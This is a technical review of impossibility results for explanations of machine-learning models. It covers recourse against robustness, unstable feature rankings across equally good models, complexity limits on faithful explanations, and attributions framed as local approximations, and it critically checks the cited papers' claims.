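Above $x=0.25$ only moving right provides recourse, and below $x=-0.25$ only moving left does. A recourse-sensitive attribution is therefore positive above 0.25 and negative below −0.25. If it is also continuous, it must equal zero somewhere between them. But everyone in that range has recourse in both directions, and a zero attribution gives them no direction to move.

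The overlap causes the conflict, which disappears if the user's reach is shorter. With a reach of 0.5, no user between −0.25 and 0.25 can gain enough. The attribution can be zero there, so $\phi(x)=2x$ is both continuous and recourse sensitive.

For a general utility, we know only that changing the score from $z_1$ to $z_2$ is good enough, so the proof replaces the parabola with a flat-bottomed trough. The score is $z_1$ in the middle and $z_2$ beyond either side. The trough is wide enough that a user near one side can't reach the other, but narrow enough that a user in the middle can reach both. By the same argument, the attribution must then be zero somewhere in the middle. For models with many features, the proof places the trough along the segment and makes the score depend only on position along it.

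### How known methods fail

SmoothGrad is continuous, so on the parabola it must fail to guide recourse for at least one input. Its attribution is $2x$ for every noise level, and it fails only at $x=0$.

If the aim is to give similar people similar advice, the users on either side of the input where the method fails matter more than the failure itself. At 0.01 and −0.01, the attributions are 0.02 and −0.02. The method counts as robust because these two vectors are close, but one user should go right and the other left, so continuity is a poor measure of whether advice is consistent.

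Integrated Gradients can fail over a much wider range. In Fokkema and colleagues' example, the model is $f(x)=e^{-x^2}$, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to reduce the output by some factor. Completeness makes the attribution $f(x)-1$, which is negative, and so points left, everywhere except at 0. Suppose the user wants to halve the output and can move by 1. For every user above about $x=0.15$, only moving right is enough, so the attribution points the wrong way. At $x=2$, following it to $x=1$ would raise the output from 0.02 to 0.37. Reversing the sign, since the user wants a lower output, would make the attribution fail below about $x=-0.15$ instead.

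For LIME and SHAP, the counterexample is a classifier of profile pictures. It subtracts the background's average brightness from the person's, squares the difference, and accepts the picture if the result is above a threshold. This is the same parabola with contrast in place of $x$, because a user can increase the contrast by making the background either darker or lighter. Fokkema and colleagues made 53 profile pictures from one icon and show the attributions for several of them.

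For one rejected picture, the gradient and one version of LIME point towards higher contrast, but SHAP and another version of LIME don't. For another rejected picture, every method gives all pixels the same value, which is large and positive for one version of LIME, tiny and negative for SHAP, and zero for the rest. Brightening or darkening the whole picture equally doesn't change the contrast, so none of these attributions helps, although the picture would have been accepted with a darker background. The paper treats Integrated Gradients as identical to the gradient here, which leaves out the multiplication by each pixel's distance from the baseline. The correct formula also gives zero when person and background are equally bright.

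Counterfactual explanations, by contrast, guide recourse but are not always robust. A counterfactual explanation is an altered input $x^{cf}$, close to the original input $x$, that would have received a different decision. The difference $x^{cf}-x$ has one number per feature, so it is an attribution in the theorem's sense. It is recourse sensitive because it gives the direction to an input that receives a different decision. The theorem therefore implies that, for some models, this attribution changes discontinuously as $x$ varies.

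Suppose a classifier with two features rejects every input inside the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The nearest accepted input lies directly away from the origin. From $(0.01,0)$ it is $(1,0)$, and from $(-0.01,0)$ it is $(-1,0)$, so two users 0.02 apart are told to move in opposite directions. At the origin every direction is equally good, and no choice there makes the attribution continuous.

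### Restricting the model

One way to avoid this conflict is to use only models for which the nearest accepted input is always unique. Fokkema and colleagues prove that $x^{cf}-x$ is both recourse sensitive and continuous if $f$ is continuous, the user's only constraint is how far she can change her input, and the set of accepted inputs is convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it).

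Two simple lending rules show how restrictive this is. Both use savings and income, scaled so that the lender's standard for each is 1. If the lender requires *both* to be at least 1, the accepted applicants form a convex set. A rejected applicant reaches the nearest accepted input by raising each feature that is below 1 to 1, and this advice changes continuously from one applicant to the next.

If the lender requires only that savings or income be at least 1, the set of accepted applicants isn't convex. Suppose applicants can raise only one feature, by at most 0.6. Someone with savings of 0.5 and no income has to save more, and someone with income of 0.5 and no savings has to earn more. A continuous path of applicants connects these two through someone with 0.5 of each, and everyone on it has recourse. Somewhere along the path, the advice must switch from savings to income. The attribution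 can have only one nonzero entry, so it can't switch without jumping or passing through zero. The score in this example never falls when savings or income rises, so requiring this of a model doesn't remove the conflict.

Allowing the applicant with 0.5 of each feature to change both at once doesn't help either. The natural compromise is to raise both equally, but a total distance of 0.6 gets her only to about 0.92 on each, and the lender still rejects her.

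The sufficient condition generalizes to other utilities. The set of good-enough inputs may depend on the user, as long as it is closed and doesn't grow, shrink or shift suddenly as $x$ changes. The nearest-input attribution is then continuous wherever the nearest input is unique.

For models with a single feature, Fokkema and colleagues establish exactly when an attribution can be both robust and recourse-sensitive. If no user is satisfied where she is, such an attribution exists if and only if everyone with recourse can be assigned a direction that works for them, left or right, so that the group assigned left and the group assigned right do not touch. For example, if everyone who can move left can also move right, the attribution can assign "right" to everyone with recourse.

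The V-shaped savings score from the guessing theorem, which is 1 at zero savings, falls to 0.8 and then rises, fails this condition. Suppose an applicant can change her savings by at most 0.5, without going below zero, and needs to raise her score by at least 0.1. Lowering her savings works if they are between 0.4 and 0.82, and raising them works if they are at least 0.48. Applicants with savings between 0.4 and 0.48 must therefore lower them, and those above 0.82 must raise them. Everyone in between has recourse, so the two groups are not separated by a gap where recourse is impossible.

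If the user can change several features, but only one at a time, the same test applies with two groups per feature, one for raising it and one for lowering it, and no two groups may touch. The paper leaves open the case where the user can change features jointly, since there are then infinitely many directions to choose from.

Fokkema and colleagues expect the problem in most non-trivial models, including decision trees, neural networks and linear models with one squared feature. That is plausible because it takes so little to cause the problem, but the pictures made from one icon can't show how many real applicants are affected.

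### Changing what the explanation contains

The theorem assumes that an attribution is a single vector over the original features. An explanation could instead describe the change using a more abstract feature, such as the contrast in a profile picture. "Increase the contrast" is correct advice for every rejected picture, and it doesn't change abruptly at zero contrast, because it lets the user choose between a darker and a lighter background. This approach requires an abstract feature that the user understands and that makes the model simple to describe, and a neural network may not have one.

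Another option is to return all the directions that work. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that notions of continuity for sets would make robustness easier to satisfy. The parabola example only partly supports this. The list of options is "right" above 0.25, "left or right" between −0.25 and 0.25, and "left" below −0.25. The list isn't continuous in the usual sense for sets, because "left" disappears abruptly at 0.25. But users just above and just below 0.25 still have "right" in common, and no small step turns one instruction into its opposite, which seems to be most of what people wanted from robustness.

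### Is robustness worth demanding?

Fokkema and colleagues think that when the purpose is recourse, providing it should take priority over robustness. Two of them later co-wrote *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2024), which concludes that recourse can do harm at the level of the whole system and is "not reliably beneficial". That is a reason to ask whether people should get recourse at all, but it doesn't make a robust attribution that fails to guide recourse any more useful.

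In the circle example, the required change jumps at the centre, which is as far from the decision boundary as a rejected user can be, because the nearest accepted inputs are equally far away in every direction. Close to the boundary, where a small change can reverse the outcome, the nearest accepted input is unique and the required change shrinks smoothly to zero. A boundary with many folds would have points with more than one nearest accepted input closer to it.

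For the either/or lender, the nearest accepted input is ambiguous only for applicants whose savings and income are exactly equal, and such ties have measure zero for any accepted set of this kind. But everyone near a tie has a close neighbour who gets different advice, and Fokkema and colleagues note that in extreme cases this could apply to every user.

Whether that harms anyone depends on why one wanted robustness. One good reason is that records contain errors, and advice that works only for the exact recorded values is fragile. Advice that changes abruptly between applicants can still withstand such errors. The applicant with 0.5 of each feature can raise either by up to 0.6 and needs only 0.5, so advice to save more still works if her true savings are 0.45. She needs advice that survives small errors, and it doesn't matter much if her neighbour gets different advice. If the reason is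 equal treatment, a list of options serves it better than a vector that shrinks to zero where the advice switches.

Other kinds of robustness, such as having advice still work after the lender retrains the model, raise separate problems. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) finds that requiring more of this robustness pushes people towards regions where positive outcomes dominate, and so towards the behaviour of the majority. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) proves that advice can't always be safe against uncertainty about which feature causes which.

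### When the model's output jumps

The parabola, the trough and the circle are all continuous models. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise*, consider models whose output jumps, as the output of a decision tree does at every split. They call an explanation $E$ locally faithful at $x$ if there is a constant $c>0$ such that, for every $x'$ close enough to $x$,

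$$d\bigl(E(x),E(x')\bigr)\ge c\,\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert,$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two explanations. Their theorem is that no locally faithful explanation is stable at a point where the model's output jumps. The proof takes two lines. At a jump, inputs arbitrarily close to $x$ have outputs that differ from $f(x)$ by at least some fixed amount $\eta$. By local faithfulness their explanations then differ from $E(x)$ by at least $c\eta$, however close the inputs are.

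Suppose the model outputs 1 if savings are at least 1 and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is someone with no savings. A complete attribution then gives savings a score of 0 when they are 0.999 and a score of 1 when they are 1.

The result is much shallower than the one about recourse because its premise nearly contains its conclusion. If an explanation must change at least in proportion to the output, it will jump when the output jumps. The premise is also too strong. A linear model's gradient is the same everywhere while its output changes, so the gradient isn't locally faithful, even though Sengupta and colleagues use it as their example of perfect stability.

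The result also does not rule out stable recourse. For the same savings threshold, the attribution $\max(0,\,1-\text{savings})$ is the amount the applicant still has to save. It is recourse sensitive and continuous, even at the threshold, where the decision jumps. It fails local faithfulness, but it gives the applicant the information they need.

Sengupta and colleagues introduced the faithfulness condition to exclude explanations that are stable because they are uninformative. Their experiments show why such a condition is needed. In one, they scored explanations from 0 to 1 for stability over time and trained a linear model on the features that each explanation ranked highest. A constant explanation scored 1 for stability but its features predicted nothing, whereas gradient times input scored 0.21 and its features accounted for 87% of the variance.

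Two suggested remedies are to smooth the model or to measure stability only away from the jumps. Smoothing changes the model and may change who gets the loan. Measuring away from the jumps leaves out the applicants just below a threshold, who could often change the decision with the least effort.

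## Why a feature ranking cannot hold for every equally good model

In the previous section, an attribution was robust if a small change in the input changed it only slightly. Users may also want an explanation to stay the same when the model is retrained. Suppose an analyst reports that savings matter most for repayment, but a colleague who fits the same kind of model to the same data with a different random seed finds that income matters most. Both may have described their own model correctly, but neither has learned which feature matters more for repayment.

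*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that if equally good models disagree in this way, no ranking can at once agree with every model, be the same for all of them and have no ties. These rankings order features by importance across a whole dataset, typically by average absolute SHAP value, so they summarise many attributions instead of explaining one prediction.

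### Equally good models with opposite rankings

Different models often fit the same data about equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give contradictory accounts of one event. Suppose savings $x_1$ and income $x_2$ follow the same bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is $\rho$, and repayment equals $x_1+x_2$ plus noise. Compare the models

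$$1.2\,x_1+0.8\,x_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8\,x_1+1.2\,x_2.$$

Average absolute SHAP values rank savings first for one model and income first for the other, although both models have exactly the same expected error. The models differ from $x_1+x_2$ by $\pm0.2\,(x_1-x_2)$, which adds $0.04\cdot2(1-\rho)$ to the mean squared error of each. With a correlation of 0.95 this is 0.004, about a thousandth of the variance of $x_1+x_2$. With uncorrelated features it would be 0.08, or 4% of the variance, so weighting the two features unequally adds much less error when they are correlated.

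Caraker and colleagues say that a class of models has the **Rashomon property** if, for any two features $j$ and $k$ in the same correlated group, one model in the class gives $j$ more importance and another gives $k$ more. The definition has no accuracy requirement, so the property becomes interesting when the class contains only models that someone might deploy, such as those that one training procedure produces from different seeds.

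### The contradiction

Let $f$ be a model that gives $j$ more importance than $k$, and $f'$ one that gives $k$ more importance than $j$. Call a ranking faithful to a model if it never reverses the model's order. The proof then takes four lines:

1. A ranking without ties must put one of the two features first, say $j$.
2. If the ranking is the same for every model, it also puts $j$ first for $f'$.
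3. But $f'$ gives $k$ more importance, so the ranking reverses the order of $f'$ and is not faithful to it.
4. If the ranking puts $k$ first instead, the same argument applies to $f$.

The paper calls the absence of ties "completeness", which is unrelated to attributions adding up to a total. Its printed definition of faithfulness is also stricter than the one above, because it requires the ranking to put $j$ above $k$ whenever the model gives $j$ more importance. Under that definition, a tie is unfaithful to both $f$ and $f'$, so the other two conditions are already incompatible without the ban on ties. The paper's slogan that users can "pick two" of the three properties is true only under the weaker definition.

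Under the weaker definition, allowing ties resolves the conflict. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging each feature's importance over many retrained models, which means giving up a total ranking. Interchangeable features have the same expected importance, so the averaged ranking should tie them. In practice, two averages over 25 models will almost never be exactly equal, so someone has to decide how close counts as a tie.

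One could object that the theorem merely restates its premise, since no single order can agree with two models that order a pair of features differently. The paper's introduction compares the proof to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem for voting, but an appendix calls the attribution version "trivially impossible" by comparison. Arrow derived a contradiction even though he allowed the collective ranking to depend on every voter's preferences, whereas here the ranking may not depend on the model at all.

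The objection is right about the core theorem, so the result matters only to the extent that it shows when the premise holds and how badly a single model's ranking can mislead. Its importance also depends on what the ranking is for. Someone who wants to know how one deployed model works needs a ranking faithful to that model and doesn't need it to hold for others. The conflict affects people who use one trained model to draw conclusions about borrowers, diseases or markets.

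### When the premise holds

Symmetry between features can guarantee the Rashomon property. If swapping savings and income leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping them inside a model exchanges their importances without changing its expected error. So for every model that ranks savings first, there is an equally accurate model that ranks income first, as long as the model class includes the swapped version. Classes of neural networks and tree ensembles normally do.

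The symmetry argument applies even to two independent features with equal effects, although the paper lists zero correlation as an escape from the theorem. Correlation alone is not enough. The paper also has a theorem that the Rashomon property holds for any data with correlated features, but the proof assumes that each order is equally likely, which requires symmetry. The paper's own simulations contradict this broader claim, because all the trained models ranked two features in the same order when the features had a correlation of 0.9 and true coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5.

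It is less clear how different the features must be before models rank them consistently, because two of the experiments conflict. With a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients of 1.1 and 0.9, pairs of models disagreed on the order 48% of the time in one table and never in another.

A training procedure also needs some source of variation to reach both twins. XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, produced 50 identical rankings from 50 seeds when it used every row and column for every tree. The rankings differed again when Caraker and colleagues trained it on different 80% samples of the data. A lender can therefore make its ranking reproducible by fixing the seed and the data, but this hides that a slightly different sample would have given another order.

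### Boosted trees, Lasso and random forests

The theorem doesn't determine how far apart two interchangeable features will be in a single model. Caraker and colleagues add assumptions about each type of model to work that out.

Boosted trees are built one after another, each correcting the errors that remain. If the first tree happens to split on savings, it also captures much of what income could have contributed, so later trees gain less from splitting on income. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a companion paper, presents this as a hypothesis supported by its experiments and acknowledges that SHAP rankings can also be unstable for other reasons.

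*The Attribution Impossibility* turns the hypothesis into axioms. One says that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it. Another says that among $T$ trees, the feature chosen first gets $T/(2-\rho^2)$ splits and every other feature in its group gets $(1-\rho^2)\,T/(2-\rho^2)$. Dividing one count by the other gives an importance ratio of

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

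which grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. The informal justification for these counts is weak, since it gives the first feature its full predictive strength in every later round, although earlier trees have already used some of it.

Caraker and colleagues measured the ratio of split counts in XGBoost models with 100 trees each:

| Correlation | Predicted ratio | One split per tree | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
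|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 2.28 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

The prediction is nearly five times too high for one-split trees at a correlation of 0.95, and too low for every depth at 0.3. For one-split trees, the paper gives the corrected formula $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$ with $\alpha\approx2/\pi$, the share of a normally distributed feature's variance that the best single split captures. This formula fits much better, giving 2.06 at a correlation of 0.9. But the corrected ratio never exceeds about 2.75, whereas the abstract describes unlimited growth.

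Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The paper assumes that lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group and sets the others to zero, which makes the ratio infinite at any positive correlation. This assumption can hold for near-copies, but it is false in general. In the repayment example with a correlation of 0.5, minimising half the mean squared error plus 0.3 times the sum of the absolute weights gives both features a weight of 0.8, so the ratio is 1.

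Random forests train their trees independently, so a feature picked by one tree gains no advantage in the others. If each of 10,000 trees picks one of two interchangeable features at random, a typical result is 5,050 against 4,950, a ratio of 1.02. Caraker and colleagues argue informally that the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. The importances are then nearly equal, but a ranking without ties still has to put one feature first, and which one comes first is random.

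### What machine-checking certifies

Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a program that accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. They report 305 theorems and 16 axioms. The four-line contradiction uses none of these axioms and assumes only the Rashomon property.

Lean certifies that the ratio $1/(1-\rho^2)$ follows from the assumed split counts, but it can't certify that boosted trees produce those counts, and the measurements show that they don't. The same goes for the assumption about Lasso.

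Checking the work in Lean was still useful because it exposed two early axioms that led to contradictions, and anything can be proved from contradictory axioms. One of them implied that each feature in a group comes first equally often in every collection of models, which is false for a collection of identical models. Caraker and colleagues replaced it with an explicit condition, then constructed a small example that satisfies all 14 axioms used for everything except one separate result. The example shows that these 14 axioms are consistent, but not that they are true of real models.

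The paper also contains false mathematics despite the machine-checking. According to one proposition, if all orders of $m$ interchangeable features are equally likely, a fixed ranking has an average rank correlation of $-1/(m-1)$ with the model's ranking. With two features, the correlation is 1 half the time and −1 the other half, so the average is 0, but the formula gives −1.

### How often rankings flip in practice

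The paper's headline figure comes from a survey of 77 public datasets from the OpenML CC-18 benchmark collection and scikit-learn. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each dataset with different seeds, each using random samples of the rows and columns. They ranked features by average absolute SHAP value on a fixed set of 500 examples and examined every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

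A dataset counts as unstable if even one pair of features flips order between equally good models, including a pair near the bottom of the ranking. A dataset with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, so it has many more chances for a flip than one with 10 features. As expected, instability was more common in datasets with at least 20 features (93%) than in those with fewer (35%).

The paper describes 68% as a conservative lower bound because the survey had a statistical power of only 32%. This is the chance of detecting a pair whose true minority share is exactly 10%, since detection requires at least three dissenting models out of 20. (Elsewhere the paper gives the power as 60%, which is roughly right for a true share of 15%.) Low power means the survey misses borderline pairs, so the 68% could be too low. But it could also be too high, because a pair with a true share of 5%, which should count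 as stable, still has a 7.5% chance of being flagged. If a dataset had 50 such pairs and they behaved independently, the chance of flagging at least one would be 98%.

Individual pairs of features give more convincing evidence. In a widely used breast cancer dataset, whose features describe cell nuclei in images of tissue samples, one perimeter feature and one area feature have a correlation of 0.98. Their order of importance flipped at a rate of 48% across 50 models, so which one ranks higher in a single model depends on little more than the random seed.

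The paper is an unreviewed preprint by three independent researchers. That hardly affects the contradiction, which any reader can check in a minute, but it is a reason for caution about the survey and the ratios, given the errors and conflicting figures above. The paper also wrongly credits Bilodeau and colleagues with proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although the abstract of *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* lists SHAP and Integrated Gradients as methods that have both.

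### Limits from the length of an explanation

A ranking leaves out almost everything about a model. Two papers derive limits on making a longer explanation both completely faithful and readable. They base these limits on **Kolmogorov complexity**, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object.

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) defines an explanation of a model $f$ as a function $g$ that approximates $f$ and that people can understand. Rao assumes that $g$ is simple enough to understand only if its complexity $K(g)$ is below some threshold. The central theorem is that if $g$ is significantly simpler than $f$, the two must give different outputs for at least one input. This is because if $g$ agreed with $f$ everywhere, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $f$ could not be more complex than $g$.

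A disagreement on one input is a very small failure. Suppose a lender approves everyone with savings of at least 1, except that it reverses its decision for 1,000 applicants picked at random from a million. An exact description must identify the exceptions, which takes about 11,400 bits for almost any choice of them. The savings rule fits in a sentence and is right for 99.9% of the applicants. Rao's theorem implies that this rule isn't a perfect explanation, but it doesn't show that the error has to be large enough to matter.

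Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the quality of the model to the trade-off. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. Because interpretability is hard to define, they instead require the explanation to be short, which is a necessary condition for interpretability.

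Let $Q(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the AI gives output $y$ for input $x$. An explanation $e$ is completely faithful at $x$ if a fixed program can compute these probabilities from it to any desired precision. Let $|e|$ be its length in characters, $L$ the maximum number of bits per character, and $C(y\mid x)$ the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$. Then

$$-\log Q(y\mid x)+L|e|+2\log\bigl(L|e|+1\bigr)\;\ge\;C(y\mid x)+c,$$

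where the constant $c$ doesn't depend on the AI, the input or the output. The first term measures performance, since it is small when the AI gives a high probability to the correct output. Averaging over inputs and correct outputs gives the trade-off between the four conditions.

A coding argument shows why such an inequality holds. Anyone who can compute the probabilities from $e$ can encode $y$ in about $-\log Q(y\mid x)$ bits with a standard code. The explanation and the code word together form a program that reconstructs $y$, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such program. The remaining logarithm accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

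Suppose the shortest program for a correct image has a million bits and the AI's code word for it has 200,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, a completely faithful explanation of the AI's behaviour on that one prompt needs about 114,000 characters at 7 bits each, roughly the length of a short book.

The inequality imposes no meaningful constraint when a lender answers only "approve" or "reject". A short program can print either answer, so $C(y\mid x)$ is always small. The sentence "this model approves you with probability 0.3" is a completely faithful explanation in Suzuki and Wang's sense, although it gives the applicant no reason for that probability.

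A developer cannot use either complexity result to determine whether a particular model is too complex to explain, because no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general. Suzuki and Wang also consider only completely faithful explanations, and they leave the limits on partly faithful ones to future work. They recommend explaining the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for the application. Feature attributions are not completely faithful, since two lenders with different scoring formulas can share the vector $(1/2,\,1/2)$. Rao likewise argues that an explanation can be much simpler if it has to be accurate only in a relevant region. For example, the one-sentence savings rule is exactly right for an applicant whose region contains none of the 1,000 exceptions.

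## Attributions as simple approximations over different neighbourhoods

An explanation can be much simpler than the model if it only has to be accurate in one region. Han and colleagues apply this idea to feature attributions in a framework they call local function approximation. One chooses a set of altered inputs around the input being explained, then finds the simple model that best approximates the original model on that set. The simple model's weights are the attribution.

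### Four choices

Specifying a method takes four choices. The first is a class $\mathcal G$ of simple models, which for all the methods below are linear functions. The others are a neighbourhood distribution $\mathcal Z$ that produces random noise $\xi$, a rule $\oplus$ for combining the noise with the input (usually adding or multiplying), and a loss $\ell$ that measures how badly a simple model $g$ imitates $f$ on the altered input $x_\xi=x\oplus\xi$. The explanation is the simple model with the smallest expected loss:

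$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\;\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\,\ell(f,g,x,\xi).$$

Han and colleagues call a loss valid if its expected value is zero exactly when $f$ and $g$ agree on every altered input. They use two losses, squared error between the outputs of $f$ and $g$, and gradient matching, which is the squared length of the difference between their gradients with respect to the noise. Adding a constant to $g$ doesn't change the gradient matching loss, so this loss determines the weights of $g$ but not its constant term.

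The table lists the eight methods in the framework and the weights each one produces for the loan applicant at $(1,1)$ under the score $x_1\cdot x_2^2$. C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds continuous noise to the features instead of switching them on and off.

| Method | Altered inputs | Loss | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME ($\sigma=0.5$) | $x+\xi$, Gaussian noise | squared error | 1.25, 2 |
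| SmoothGrad ($\sigma=0.5$) | $x+\xi$, Gaussian noise | gradient matching | 1.25, 2 |
| Gradient | $x+\xi$, Gaussian noise with $\sigma\to0$ | gradient matching | 1, 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | $\xi x$, with $\xi$ uniform from 0 to 1 | gradient matching | 1/3, 2/3 |
| Gradient times input | $\xi x$, with $\xi$ uniform from $a$ to 1, $a\to1$ | gradient matching | 1, 2 |
| LIME (width 1) | on/off masks, exponential kernel | squared error | 0.73, 0.73 |
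| KernelSHAP | on/off masks, Shapley kernel | squared error | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Occlusion | one feature switched off at a time | squared error on the change in $f$ | 1, 1 |

Multiplying by noise moves an input towards zero, so the last five rows assume a zero baseline. For any other baseline, one first subtracts the baseline value from each feature.

### Deriving the weights

SmoothGrad is the easiest case. At the altered input $x+\xi$ the model has the gradient $\nabla f(x+\xi)$, while a linear function has the same gradient $w$ everywhere. The expected loss is therefore

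$$\mathbb E\,\bigl\lVert\nabla f(x+\xi)-w\bigr\rVert^2.$$

The mean of a random vector is the fixed vector with the smallest average squared distance from it, so $w=\mathbb E\,\nabla f(x+\xi)$, which is SmoothGrad. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the loan applicant's weights $(1+\sigma^2,\,2)$ approach the gradient, $(1,2)$.

C-LIME gives the same weights as SmoothGrad for smooth models, although it compares outputs instead of slopes. Its least-squares solution is $w=\mathbb E[f(x+\xi)\,\xi]/\sigma^2$, which equals the average gradient by Stein's lemma, an identity for the normal distribution. The two methods differ if the model jumps. For example, if a score jumps from 0 to 1 when savings reach 1.1, SmoothGrad gives an applicant with savings of 1 an attribution of 0, because the slope is zero on both sides of the jump. C-LIME with $\sigma=0.2$ gives her about 1.76.

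For Integrated Gradients, imagine that each feature has a dial $\xi_i$ that scales it between zero and the applicant's value. All the dials are at the same random setting $\alpha$. Turning dial $i$ alone changes the output at the rate $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i(\alpha x)$. The simple model is now a function of the dials, $g(\xi)=w\cdot\xi$, so its rate of change is $w_i$. Once again the mean minimises the loss:

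$$w_i=x_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x)\,d\alpha.$$

The applicant's two rates are $\alpha^2$ and $2\alpha^2$, which average to 1/3 and 2/3 as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. If $\alpha$ varies only in a narrow interval just below 1, the same calculation gives gradient times input.

The paper describes the dials $\xi$ inconsistently, as a single number in its table and as a vector in its proof. The derivation works only if the dials are separate but share one setting. If each dial were set independently, the weights would be $(1/3,\,1/2)$, which don't add up to the score. If there were only one dial, the loss would compare $3\alpha^2$ with $w_1+w_2$, so any two weights that sum to 1 would be equally good.

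KernelSHAP is a weighted least-squares fit to the model's outputs on masked inputs. A mask that keeps $k$ of the $n$ features and resets the others to the baseline has the weight

$$\pi(k)=\frac{n-1}{\binom nk\,k\,(n-k)}.$$

With four features, the weight is 1/4 for a mask that keeps one or three of them and 1/8 for a mask that keeps two. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full masks, so their weight is infinite. $g$ must therefore match the model exactly at the baseline and at the input, which makes the attributions complete.

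The case of two features shows why the fit gives Shapley values. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the rise in output when only one feature is on, and $v_{12}$ the rise when both are. The fit minimises $(v_1-w_1)^2+(v_2-w_2)^2$ subject to $w_1+w_2=v_{12}$. The weights must therefore sum to $v_1+v_2$ plus the joint amount $v_{12}-v_1-v_2$, and the squared error is smallest when the joint amount is split equally between them. Each weight is then what the feature adds alone plus half of the joint amount, which is its Shapley value. For the applicant, $v_1=v_2=0$ and $v_{12}=1$, so both weights are 1/2. Lundberg and Lee proved the general case.

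LIME uses the same masks but gives more weight to those that switch off fewer features. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) gives a more readable description of such a neighbourhood, in which each feature independently keeps its value with probability $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})$. A larger $\sigma$ makes the explanation more local. At $\sigma=1$ this probability is 0.73, and the distribution is the same as in the LIME example. Savings raise the masked loan score only if payment history is on, so their weight is the probability that payment history is on, 0.73. This assumes that $g$ has a constant term. Han and colleagues omit this term from their linear models, which would make the LIME weights 0.42 each.

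Occlusion matches the framework least well. According to the paper's table, it fits a simple model to $f$ on inputs that keep a single feature, which would give the applicant attributions of $(0,0)$. In the appendix, it instead fits the simple model to the drop in output when that feature is switched off. This gives the correct $(1,1)$, but the simple model then approximates differences in $f$'s output rather than $f$ itself.

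A "local" neighbourhood can reach far from the input. The Integrated Gradients neighbourhood extends to the baseline, and KernelSHAP gives the baseline infinite weight, however far it is from the applicant. An approximation can therefore fit well over such a neighbourhood and still have the failures close to the input that the guessing theorem describes.

### Methods outside the framework

A best approximation depends only on the model's outputs, so DeepLIFT and related methods that change how a network passes quantities backwards can't be described this way. For example, DeepLIFT gave different attributions for two ReLU networks with identical outputs. Methods that report only absolute values don't fit either, because they can't recover a negative weight.

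Han and colleagues also exclude FullGrad and Grad-CAM, a method that uses a network's internal layers to highlight regions of an image. They say both produce attributions that don't depend on the model, which seems too strong. They are probably concerned that one can add the same function to every class's raw score, which changes the slopes but not the predicted probabilities. But the framework includes the plain gradient, which has the same weakness when applied to a raw score. A better reason to exclude FullGrad is that it credits individual biases. The bias of −1 belongs to a different unit in each of the two ReLU networks, so FullGrad also gives different results for the same function.

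### No free lunch

Han and colleagues use the framework to prove that no explanation is accurate in every neighbourhood. Take the worst loss of each simple model over all possible inputs $z$, and let $d$ be the smallest of these worst losses:

$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\,\max_{z}\,\ell(f,g,z).$$

By the theorem, however well an explanation $g^*$ fits one neighbourhood of $x$, its largest loss in some other neighbourhood of $x$ is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$.

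The proof uses the straight line from $x$ to the input where $g^*$ has its largest loss as the new neighbourhood. The largest loss of $g^*$ on this line is therefore its largest loss anywhere. This is at least $d$, because $d$ is the smallest worst-case loss that any model in the class achieves.

For the loan score, let both features range from 0 to 1. For any linear formula, with or without a constant, the values at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ have the same sum as the values at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. For the loan score, these sums are 1 and 0. The formula's errors at the four corners must account for this difference of 1, so at least one error is 1/4 or more. The formula based on the applicant's gradient, $x_1+2x_2-2$, is nearly exact close to $(1,1)$ but has a much larger error at the baseline, where it gives −2 instead of 0.

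One objection is that the theorem has little to do with explanations. Its proof works for any simple approximation to any complicated function, and the main step is just the definition of a minimum. The new neighbourhood can also extend far beyond any input the user cares about, and the error may be large only at its far end. The framework chooses explanations by their average loss, whereas the theorem concerns the largest loss, so it doesn't show that $g^*$ would do badly in the new neighbourhood by the framework's usual standard.

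These objections are correct, but they don't undermine Han and colleagues' practical conclusion that it is futile to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood. A user who asks how important savings are without specifying one has left out information that the answer depends on, and better methods can't supply it.

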